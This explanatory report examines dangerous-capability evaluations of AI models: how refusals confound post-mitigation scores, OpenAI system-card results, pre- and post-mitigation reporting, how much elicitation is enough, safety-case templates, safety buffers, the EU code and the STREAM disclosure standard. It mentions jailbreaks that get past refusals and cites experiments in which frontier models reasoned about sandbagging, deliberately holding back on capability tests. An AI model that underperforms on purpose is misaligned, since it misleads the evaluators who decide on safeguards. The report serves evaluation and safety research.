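A model with the safety training intended for release can fail a dangerous question because it doesn't know the answer or because it declines to give it. A post-mitigation score therefore mixes ability with willingness. If a refused attempt earns nothing, the score is the product of two numbers:

score = e × q

Here e is the share of attempts in which the model engages with the task, and q is its success rate on those attempts.

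Suppose that Model A and Model B each score 10% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Model A refuses 80% of the questions and gets half of the rest right. Model B answers every question and gets 10% right. If someone finds a way around the refusals, Model A's score could rise to about 50%, while Model B's would stay at 10%. Model A is therefore more worrying, but a system card that gave only the scores would make the two look equally capable.

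The 50% is an estimate, since Model A may have refused the hardest questions. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 10%, if it would get all the refused questions wrong, to 90%, if it would get them all right.

The formula helps to interpret GPT-6 Astra's score of 63.33% on OpenAI's 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge. Astra refused or held back on 16 questions. It engaged with the other 44 (e = 73%) and got 38 of them right, or 86%. To reach OpenAI's threshold of 80%, it needed 10 more correct answers. That would have required a success rate of only 63% on the 16 questions it withheld, so Astra would probably have reached the threshold without the refusals, unless those questions were much harder than the rest.

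When a model gets several attempts at each task, its score also depends on whether it refuses at random or always refuses the same tasks. Suppose Model A gets 12 attempts at each task. If it refuses a random 80% of attempts, it has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. If it always refuses the same 80% of tasks, its score can't exceed 20%, however many attempts it gets.

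The value of e also depends on how people ask. Testers usually make their requests plainly, while an attacker may use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Before releasing o1, OpenAI let the public try to jailbreak it in an online arena run by the company Gray Swan. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that o1's rate was higher because its answers after a jailbreak were longer and more detailed, so more of them counted as severe violations.

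### What OpenAI reported for o1

OpenAI's o1 card, from December 2024, is still useful because it includes results for both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of the model. OpenAI handled refusals in several ways.

OpenAI's o1 system card gives no overall win rates for post-mitigation models on long written questions about creating biological threats, because those models consistently refused at certain stages. In that test, 46 biology experts compared models' answers with those of human experts. Pre-mitigation o1 won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out. OpenAI also excluded post-mitigation o1 from a test of political persuasion, where the pre-mitigation version won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o. Omitting these scores was better than printing low ones that readers might mistake for a lack of skill,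 but refusal rates would have been more informative.

OpenAI reported o1's hacking results for the post-mitigation version, without a refusal rate. It described attempts in which o1 had good insights but carried them out poorly, or failed to change an unsuccessful strategy. It didn't mention refusals, which suggests that e was close to 100%. But q doesn't measure only hacking skill. OpenAI blamed o1's low scores on weak instruction-following, which reduces q even when a model has the skill.

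OpenAI used a third method for a set of computer tasks related to acquiring resources, such as setting up a language model on a server. Post-mitigation o1-preview frequently refused one of the subtasks. To make its chart of success rates easier to read, OpenAI plotted only the higher-scoring version of each model. This also suits a dangerous-capability test because the higher score gives a stronger lower bound on capability. But a bar labelled "o1" doesn't show which version produced the result.

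In the nuclear assessment of o1, refusals affected what OpenAI described as a capability rating. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation model and rated 10 of the conversations as Medium risk. The post-mitigation model refused all the prompts that had led to Medium or High ratings, and OpenAI rated its capability to help create radiological and nuclear weapons as Low. The experts' ratings of the pre-mitigation model would be more relevant to a reader who wants to know how much o1 could help someone who got past its refusals.

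### Do the two versions differ only in their refusals?

Comparing scores before and after mitigation would isolate the effect of refusals if the two versions of the model were otherwise identical. Results from the tasks of finding a virus genome and ordering DNA suggest that they sometimes weren't. The table combines results for o1-preview and o1 with those OpenAI (2025) published in January 2025 for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

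| Model | Task | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, no browser | Find the genome | 0% | 100% |
| o1, no browser | Find the genome | 83% | 83% |
| o3-mini, no browser | Find the genome | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini with a browser | Find the genome | 92% | 92% |
| o3-mini with a browser | Order the DNA | 92% | 0% |

Refusals can explain a lower score after safety training, but they can't explain o1-preview's rise from 0% to 100% unless the pre-mitigation version was the one refusing. Chance is also unlikely, because if both versions had a 50% chance of success on each run, the probability of ten straight failures for one and ten straight successes for the other would be about one in a million. OpenAI notes that its pre-mitigation models went through different post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves, so the versions may have differed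 in how well they used tools or followed instructions. The pre-mitigation runs may also have been faulty.

OpenAI also says that the rates come from ten runs, but ten runs can produce only multiples of 10%. The 83% and 92% in the table would fit 10 and 11 successes out of 12, and the 17% that o1 scored on the genome task with a browser would fit 2 out of 12. OpenAI doesn't explain the mismatch. It also labels the rates "pass@10", although ten runs of a single task could give a pass@10 of only 0% or 100%.

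The o3-mini results with a browser are easier to interpret. The success rate for ordering DNA fell from 92% to 0% after mitigation, while the rate for finding the genome stayed the same. If the mitigation had damaged the model's general ability to use a browser, both rates would probably have fallen. The model most likely refused to order the DNA, although only the transcripts could confirm this. The 0% is therefore poor evidence that o3-mini was unable to order DNA.

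A pre-mitigation model can also avoid complying with dangerous requests. On OpenAI's standard test of requests for prohibited content, such as threats or help with violent crime, pre-mitigation o1 avoided unsafe answers 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the category. OpenAI had trained pre-mitigation o3-mini specifically not to refuse, yet it avoided unsafe answers 90% to 100% of the time on the standard test and 52% to 86% of the time on a harder set of requests. These rates count harmless answers as well as refusals, but they are high enough that readers shouldn't assume e is 100% just because a developer calls a model pre-mitigation.

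Whether a model beats a human baseline can also depend on which version is tested. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 68%, above the 63% that OpenAI used as the score of an 80th-percentile expert. The post-mitigation version didn't beat that baseline. A reader who saw only one score could misjudge how the other version compared with experts.

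A model can get the same score before and after mitigations even when there is a problem with the test. The pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of o3-mini both scored 0% when OpenAI asked them to reproduce code changes made by its own engineers. OpenAI suspected that the model scored low because it followed instructions poorly and was confused about the tool format. It kept trying to use a tool that didn't exist, despite repeated corrections. If a fault affects both versions equally, comparing their scores can't show how much the fault lowered them.

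### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

The scores in a system card may also come from an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) than the one the developer releases. OpenAI gave this warning about o1, which it had tested in near-final form.

Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that this made the results far less useful than they appeared. He quoted social media posts by someone who used the name Roon and wrote as an OpenAI insider. Roon said that OpenAI had run the tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, but had received no substantive answer when he published two days later.

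The two accounts are compatible, since a near-final checkpoint still predates the release, but they differ on how much the model changed in between. OpenAI's warning suggests small variations, whereas Roon's posts imply that the released o1 had largely overcome the weakness that OpenAI blamed for the model's low hacking scores. The posts are informal evidence, and outsiders couldn't check the claim without results from the released version.

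If the released model was better than the earlier checkpoint, the hacking puzzles that the checkpoint solved are still good evidence of what the released model could do. Mowshowitz therefore went too far when he concluded that the hacking results were obsolete and uninformative, but he was right to worry about the puzzles that the checkpoint failed. Roon wrote that the tests were meant mainly to certify that models weren't dangerous, and a weaker checkpoint's failures are poor evidence that a stronger model isn't dangerous.

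Mowshowitz also presumed that METR had tested the final o1, but according to OpenAI, METR too had an earlier checkpoint. METR still got strong results after adapting its scaffold, so testing an early checkpoint doesn't necessarily lead to low scores. OpenAI's elicitation may have contributed to the low scores in its own tests.

OpenAI was more specific about checkpoints in the o3-mini card. It said it used a near-final checkpoint for outside red-teaming (attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour) and two persuasion tests, and the launched model for everything else. This account was incomplete, because OpenAI notes elsewhere in the card that o3-mini's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, came from another non-final checkpoint. That checkpoint scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools, while the launched model scored 39% with a simpler public scaffold.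 The difference in scaffolds probably accounts for much of the gap, but the checkpoints also differed, so readers can't tell from these scores exactly how much.

### A score of 0% from a capable model

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) reports results from before and after safety mitigations for deep research, a service that searches the web and writes reports using an early version of the o3 model. On long written questions about biological threats, the pre-mitigation version scored above 20% in each of five categories without a browser. The post-mitigation version scored 0% in the four categories that concern the physical steps of making and releasing a threat, because it reliably refused to answer.

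When e is zero, the score is zero whatever the value of q. As with the released gpt-oss, the result shows that the refusals worked on plainly worded questions but gives no information about the model's biological knowledge. In the same document, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A reader who saw only the 0% could easily have concluded the opposite.

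OpenAI didn't always put the same effort into testing the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions. For the hacking puzzles and SWE-bench, it manually adjusted the settings and tools of the pre-mitigation version that had no browser to get better results, but it didn't do this for the post-mitigation version. Any gap between the two on these tests therefore includes the effects of both the extra elicitation and safety training.

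OpenAI published only post-mitigation results for its persuasion tests. It reasoned that deep research didn't refuse these tasks, so the production version already represented the most that elicitation could achieve. This assumes that safety training affects a score only through refusals. One of the tests measured how often a model posing as a con artist got another model to make a payment. In an earlier run of this test, pre-mitigation o3-mini received a payment 79% of the time, and OpenAI found that mitigation lowered the rate. OpenAI didn't say whether refusals caused the drop. A model might also agree to play the con artist but do it less effectively, which would lower q rather than e.

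A post-mitigation score can also be too high. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, post-mitigation deep research solved 91% of OpenAI's college-level hacking puzzles with a browser and 55% without the browser. OpenAI discovered that the model had often found hints or complete solutions online. When OpenAI removed those runs, the single-attempt success rate with a browser fell from 56.8% to 39%, about the same as without one, so there was little sign that the browser had made the model better at hacking.

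### How the 2025 framework changed OpenAI's ratings

Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was High or below. Stronger refusals could therefore, in principle, make a dangerous model eligible for release. But as a precaution, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave o1 and o3-mini the same risk levels after mitigation as they had before it.

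OpenAI first used Version 2 of the framework in April 2025, for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Its summary of the results (OpenAI, 2025) no longer gave separate ratings before and after mitigation, and reported that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI also no longer tracked persuasion, the category in which it had left o1 out of one test because of refusals.

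The new summary focused on whether a model had reached a level of capability, which refusals shouldn't affect. But refusals still affected the individual test scores, as Astra's results show. The summary also didn't settle which checkpoint's results readers were seeing. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini, and METR's published results came from earlier checkpoints.

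### The case for reporting both numbers

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test every frontier model with and without its mitigations and report both sets of results. Pre-mitigation results help estimate how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, for example because an attacker jailbroke it, retrained it through the developer's fine-tuning service or stole its weights. Post-mitigation results measure how well the safeguards work. For Bowen and colleagues, these safeguards can include input and output filters as well as the safety training that OpenAI's term covers.

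They describe four possible combinations of results.

| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find no dangerous ability | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but future models need better safeguards |
| Tests find dangerous ability | May be safe as a restricted online service if the developer protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

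A reader needs both numbers to identify the right cell. Strong refusals alone don't show whether the developer could safely publish the model's weights, and a lack of dangerous ability alone doesn't show whether the safeguards would hold for a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' practices and found that few reported both pre- and post-mitigation results. Google tested only the post-mitigation version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't state how often those versions refused. OpenAI's o1 card was the most complete. Independent testers mostly worked with post-mitigation models, possibly because developers didn't give them access to other versions.

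Bowen and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI had the same problem in their own experiment, because they had no access to pre-mitigation models. They estimated ability using about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which were harmless enough that the released models almost never refused them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier considered unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model had complied.

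| Model | Correct multiple-choice answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests several times as often. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as often as o1 but answered far fewer of the chemistry questions correctly. Reporting only capability scores or only compliance rates would have hidden one of these differences.

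The experiment is less useful for deciding which models are safe. Bowen and colleagues used 60% accuracy as the limit for acceptable knowledge, which put GPT-4o and o1 in the dangerous row of their scheme. They also considered an 80% limit, which moved all four models into the safer row. In a later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), they call both the 60% limit and their 20% limit for compliance arbitrary. The compliance rates are also imprecise. If a model complied with 5 of the 39 requests (13%), its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, which includes values on both sides of the 20% limit.

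The multiple-choice score is also an imperfect substitute for a pre-mitigation test. Bowen and colleagues partly checked whether it can serve as one by fine-tuning open-weight Llama 3 models to stop refusing. Refusals fell sharply, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed about the same, which suggests that safety training hadn't hidden much of what those questions measure. But choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through a chemical procedure, so a multiple-choice test can't establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro would be safe with open weights, and Bowen and colleagues suggested only that they might be.

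Even a developer that publishes both scores should report the refusal rate separately, because readers can't reliably work it out from the scores. If the two versions differed only in their refusals, and the pre-mitigation version never refused, dividing the post-mitigation score by the pre-mitigation score would give e, the share of questions the post-mitigation version engages with. On SecureBio's virology questions, deep research with a browser scored 62% before mitigation and 55% after, which would make e 89%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, o3-mini scored 18% before and 23% after, which would make e 128%. A model can't engage with more than 100% of the questions, so something other than refusals must have affected the scores. With only 108 questions, it may have been chance.

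### Objections to publishing both

One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument that a model is safe. If the model has no dangerous abilities before mitigation, it doesn't matter much whether it refuses, and if it reliably refuses after mitigation, its hidden abilities may not matter either. Bowen and colleagues reply that test results should also help developers and governments prepare for later models and for safeguard failures.

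Their reply is stronger for pre-mitigation results. A developer with convincing evidence that a model can't cause serious harm can reasonably release it before perfecting its refusals. But a developer that relies on refusals is assuming that nobody will get past them. Without a pre-mitigation score, readers can't tell how serious the consequences would be if someone did.

Another objection is that capability tests give only lower bounds, so even a pre-mitigation score may be far too low. Using one removes at most the error caused by refusals, and a poor scaffold, a small token budget or a broken test can still lower the score. Bowen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers allow a safety margin, but they don't say how large it should be.

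Testing a model without safeguards also creates a security risk. A developer may have to train a helpful-only version for the purpose, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk. Developers already have to protect the weights of the released model, since a thief could fine-tune them to remove the refusals, but stealing a helpful-only version would save the thief that step.

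Developers can run the tests without publishing the raw scores. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen and colleagues accept that security concerns may prevent developers from publishing everything. They want developers to at least disclose whether a model crossed each capability threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. They also ask developers to consider publishing raw scores, as OpenAI did for o1. Where full publication would be dangerous, developers would give their methods and results confidentially to government AI safety institutes, which would publish summaries.

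Raw scores could help an attacker choose which model to jailbreak or steal. However, a percentage contains no dangerous instructions, and an announcement that a model has crossed a threshold would give an attacker much the same information. Reporting only whether a model crossed the threshold also makes it harder for others to check the developer's conclusion. If readers learn only that a pre-mitigation model scored below a 30% threshold, they can't tell whether it scored 5% or 29%. At 29%, repairing a few faulty tasks or using a slightly better scaffold could put the model over the threshold.

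## How much elicitation is enough to say a model lacks a capability?

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually has to argue that the model can't do something dangerous. A low score supports this argument only if more elicitation effort wouldn't have raised it much, but testers can almost always find some way to raise it. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no clear point at which testers should stop, and concede that "it remains an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate".

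Testers still have to stop somewhere, so in practice "the model can't do it" means that an attacker with a given amount of money, skill and time couldn't get the model to do it.

### Matching or exceeding the attacker

One rule is to put as much effort into elicitation as the attacker would. Shah and colleagues define elicitation as finding the score a model would reach with the fine-tuning, prompting and computing that a motivated attacker would use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) likewise accepts limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers but calls for a more thorough effort for more sophisticated ones.

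Testers rarely know what an attacker would do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that governments classify information about what their own hackers can achieve. Amateurs may also be better at elicitation than they seem. Wei and colleagues note that their cheap methods of improving a hacking agent need no expert knowledge, because the model learns from its own successes and failures.

Even testers who match the effort of a typical attacker could miss a technique that one of many attackers finds. If each attacker has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it and 1,000 try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. If that attacker publishes the technique, the others can use it too.

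A stricter rule would require testers to elicit the model's capabilities better than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. But testers lose these advantages if someone steals the weights, and they never have them with an open-weight model. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or under-elicit the model. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar rule, that testers should put in more effort than an attacker after adjusting for quality, but they reject it as probably too conservative.

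### Stopping when the score levels off

Goemans and colleagues describe a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the attacker's effort. Testers keep improving the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning on a development set until they see no spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they also know of no other method that would predictably bring a large improvement. METR's 2024 test of o1 wouldn't have met the first condition, since METR thought most of the remaining failures were spurious.

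Whether returns from elicitation have diminished depends on whether testers measure them per dollar or per doubling of the budget. Suppose a model scores 35% on a hacking test when testers spend $60 on each attempt, and each doubling of that budget adds 4 percentage points. Spending another $10 per attempt would add less than one point, so the testers might reasonably stop. But if the trend continued, the model would score 59% for an attacker who doubled the budget six times, to $3,840 per attempt.

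*Beyond Success Rate* and other studies found that success keeps rising as budgets grow, so this is a realistic problem for hacking tests. Testers should check how much success rises when the budget doubles, not just when it grows by a few dollars, and run at least some tasks at the budget an attacker could afford.

A score can also level off because the testers have run out of ideas. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 71%, while new prompts alone might have done little. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that can reduce this risk. It covers fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses outside tools properly and trying every prompting technique that could help. The institute's researchers also share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. An outside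 reviewer can check whether testers followed such a list, but the list can't include techniques nobody has discovered yet.

### Leaving a margin below the threshold

Developers can allow for missed or future techniques by introducing protections before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed this "safety buffer" in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If 60% is the dangerous score in the hacking example, a 15-point buffer would require protections at 45%. The model would still pass with the testers' score of 35%, but the attacker's 59% is 24 points higher, so the buffer would be too small.

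The buffer is hard to size because it depends on a forecast of how much attackers could raise a model's score. METR has published a short report on research that could help set a "safety margin" for later improvements to AI agents. A margin based on ordinary gains could still be too small for an exceptional one. A 15-point buffer would have fallen far short of GPT-4 Turbo's 66-point rise, but a 66-point buffer would lead to restrictions on many harmless models.

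Some developers already use buffers for a different purpose, to give themselves time to prepare safeguards before a model under development reaches the threshold. Shah and colleagues describe these margins in months or in "effective compute", which combines training compute with gains from better algorithms. A developer can't safely rely on the same margin to cover poor elicitation if growth between tests may use up all of it.

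### A safety case for a model that can't hack well enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks the hacking ability to cause unacceptable harm, even without safeguards. The elicitation part comes near the end of the argument:

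1. The developer identifies a specific danger. In the template's example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. It chooses capture-the-flag puzzles that stand in for this work and sets a threshold. The model must not help that person perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker.
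3. It reports a result below the threshold and shows, for example through an independent review, that the testers made no serious mistakes.
4. It argues that the testers didn't under-elicit the model. This requires three further claims: the testers worked hard enough, the model wasn't sandbagging, and there was no other important source of under-elicitation.

Goemans and colleagues list evidence for the fourth step and raise objections to some of it, which they call "defeaters".

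| Evidence | Objection | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Testers follow leaderboards and developer communities to learn the best current methods | Some people keep their improvements secret | Set a conservative threshold |
| Testers fine-tune the model on good examples | A government may have better examples, such as a secret database of software flaws | Set a conservative threshold |
| Fine-tuning would expose sandbagging | A sudden jump in ability might let a model resist it | Watch how abilities grow across the model family |
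| Fine-tuning would expose sandbagging | The examples may suit the model badly, or the training may not carry over to new tasks | Left for a full safety case |

The template also includes a report on the elicitation work, which independent reviewers should examine alongside the transcripts. Audits can add further support, as can following outside guidelines such as METR's. This evidence can show that the testers were careful, but it can't rule out that they overlooked a better method.

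The template uses a conservative threshold to answer two of the four objections but doesn't explain how to calculate one. A developer could follow every step and still choose a margin that is too small. The claim that there are no other sources of under-elicitation is also an unsupported assumption.

The template's treatment of sandbagging needs updating. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were very unlikely to be able to underperform strategically, but in the 2026 exploration-hacking experiments, some frontier models reasoned explicitly about holding back. The same experiments gave more support to the template's preference for supervised fine-tuning. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers have no examples to train on if a model can find a type of software flaw that no human knows about.

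Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as true or false, and suggest that developers could assign probabilities instead. That would make it easier to see how an argument weakens as it relies on more claims. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the test result is accurate and 90% confident in each of the three claims about under-elicitation. If the four claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 66%.

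### When a later discovery overturns the finding

Even a thorough test can use only the methods available at the time. After release, many more people work with the model, and one of them may find a prompt or scaffold that gives it an ability the developer had ruled out, even if its weights haven't changed. Shah and colleagues warn that such a discovery could show that the developer released the model without sufficient safeguards.

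Davidson and colleagues estimated how much such techniques had improved earlier models and expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". A technique has a gain of 5 if it improves a model's performance as much as using five times the computing in training would. Most of the techniques they studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
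|---|---|---|
| Including a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; lower on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning the model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | Unchanged |
| Running the model as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | Over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | About 80 times higher |

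The one-time cost was usually small. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, and teaching a model to use a browser took about 0.01%. Far more people can therefore afford to improve a frontier model than to train one. But Davidson and colleagues didn't include the cost of human labor, which may be much larger.

A buffer equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute would be too small to cover even one technique that improved performance on the relevant dangerous task as much as a fivefold increase.

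The study is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, ran no experiments and had little confidence in the individual estimates. Researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work, which probably makes the typical gain look larger. Most of the tests measured ordinary language, mathematics and programming skills, and a gain on one often didn't carry over to others. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without special prompting, so testers can't expect the same gain from prompting them to do it. Even so, the AI Security Institute repeats the range of 5 to 20 in its description of its protocol.

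Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques became effective only when models were large enough. A scaffold that didn't help a developer's last model may therefore help its next one, so the developer should test it again.

Wei and colleagues (2025) directly measured improvement on hacking puzzles. Because large gains required few resources, they argued that risk assessments should be "dynamic", accounting for the changes attackers could make to a model. They tried only a few simple methods and suggested that real attackers could add web browsing or study the agent's failures by hand. But they used a small model and easy puzzles, and METR found no such gain when it gave two much stronger models specialised coding tools. These results don't support a standard allowance for improvement after release, so developers need to keep retesting.

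A new result helps only if the developer can act on it. The safety case template requires developers to prepare for new kinds of attack by monitoring threats, revising the safety case when circumstances change and having an emergency plan for taking the model offline. The same measures would help if someone found a better elicitation technique. Goemans and colleagues raise two objections to relying on these measures: the harm could happen before anyone responds, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Withdrawing an open-weight model doesn't work because people already have copies, so the case for releasing one has to allow for more future improvement in elicitation from the start.

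### What the EU code and developers' frameworks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk".

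Its recitals say that developers will often need to use "at least the state of the art" in managing risk, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out, and that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Appendix 3.2 sets more specific requirements for elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them as a duty to use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the capabilities of potential attackers and the model's expected use. These methods include adjusting the computing budget, scaffold, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

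The code therefore sets a high standard for elicitation methods and also requires elicitation to match the attacker. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the code's risk levels as having "built-in safety margins". But developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could choose different attackers and margins.

The code's rules on timing help developers detect later improvements. Developers must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout its life at trigger points they define. The triggers can be based on dates, on how much computing the model uses when it runs, or on what tools it has. A developer could retest a model when users start giving it much more computing. But the lighter tests don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, so a low score on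 one may be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

Developers also make commitments in their safety frameworks, the policies that contain their capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

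OpenAI's framework scored 90% on elicitation for justifying its claim that its methods were comprehensive. Anthropic's and Microsoft's each scored 75% for recognising that testers should match realistic attackers and listing some methods, but neither gave quantities. Five developers scored zero.

The frameworks were weaker on accounting for improvements in a model's capabilities after testing. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Anthropic committed to considering widely accessible enhancements when judging a model's capabilities. Microsoft promised to retest models at least every six months to check for progress in areas "including fine-tuning and tooling". Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on this criterion, and seven scored 10% or less on committing to a regular testing schedule.

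Stelling and colleagues assessed developers' written commitments, not their actual testing. A company may test its models more or less thoroughly than its framework promises. Developers also revise their frameworks, so the scores describe the versions available in 2025. The wording can still have legal consequences, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, but a promise of "appropriate" elicitation would be much harder to enforce than a promise to test with a stated budget every six months.

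### Can testers try too hard?

Shah and colleagues doubt that outdoing every attacker at elicitation is a good use of safety effort. Skilled testers could use the time to build better safeguards. Extra elicitation can also bring little benefit. In Palisade's hacking contest, a team that spent about 500 hours on its agent solved no more puzzles than one that spent 17. And if extreme elicitation pushes a harmless model over a threshold, the developer may needlessly restrict useful work in medicine or computer security.

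METR has tried to account for these costs. It designed its example protocol for testing autonomous AI to avoid being "overly conservative" (METR, 2024), and in the accompanying guide it lists a reasonable balance between safety and cost as one of the protocol's strengths.

Testers may also be imagining an attacker who doesn't exist. Someone skilled enough to build an excellent hacking agent may be able to carry out the attack without one, while someone who needs the model's help may be unable to build the agent. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They think sophisticated attackers may have little reason to invest in elicitation until AI systems significantly exceed human abilities. But that would change if a model offered a new ability or made attacks much cheaper. For example, a government with expert hackers might still spend heavily on a mediocre AI agent if it could run thousands of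 copies.

Separating skilled attackers from unskilled ones also ignores how easily tools spread. An expert can publish a scaffold for a novice to download, so the relevant attacker may have a novice's knowledge and an expert's software. Testers should include the tools that a novice could realistically obtain, even if no novice could have made them.

The objection is strongest when more testing wouldn't change what the developer does. Once a model has crossed a threshold, or the developer has decided to apply the safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra in biology, there is less reason to keep trying to raise the model's score for that threshold. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards on the grounds that its model lacks the capability has a much stronger reason to continue. If the model scores 5% against a threshold of 60% after competent work with several scaffolds and a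 large budget, a few hundred more hours may add little. If it scores 50%, the developer should either do that work or apply the safeguards.

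## What must a system card disclose for its numbers to be judged?

Readers can judge whether a developer tried hard enough only if the developer describes how it ran the test. Suppose two system cards each report 40% on the same hacking test. One developer used a helpful-only model, a good scaffold, a large token budget and ten attempts per task. The other tested the released model with a small token budget and one attempt per task. The second model could probably score much higher with more effort, but readers couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

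The table lists the facts that would let a reader tell these cases apart. The last column shows whether STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, calls for each one.

| Fact | What readers can't tell without it | Does STREAM ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Whether the released model is stronger than the tested one | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether the score measures the model or its protections | Yes |
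| Refusal rate | How many failures came from unwillingness | Only for full credit |
| Prompts, tools and scaffold | Whether the model had a fair chance to use its skill | Yes |
| Attempts per task | Whether the model succeeds usually or only occasionally | Yes |
| Token, step or time limit | Whether runs ended before the model ran out of ideas | Only for full credit |
| Fine-tuning | Whether anyone looked for skills that prompting misses | Yes |
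| Transcript review | Whether the passes and failures were genuine | No |
| Share of failures judged spurious | How far repairs could raise the score | No |
| Uncertainty | Whether chance could explain a gap | Yes |
| Outside testers' time and access | How much it means that they found nothing | No |

Developers should give these facts for each result, because they often change the settings between tests. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that it tried several elicitation methods, including "scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Readers can't tell from this which methods it used on which tests. McCaslin and colleagues similarly point out that "custom fine-tuning" means little unless the developer describes the training data and method.

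### The STREAM standard

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should explain |
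|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what a result would prove, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods used to bring out the model's ability |
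| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
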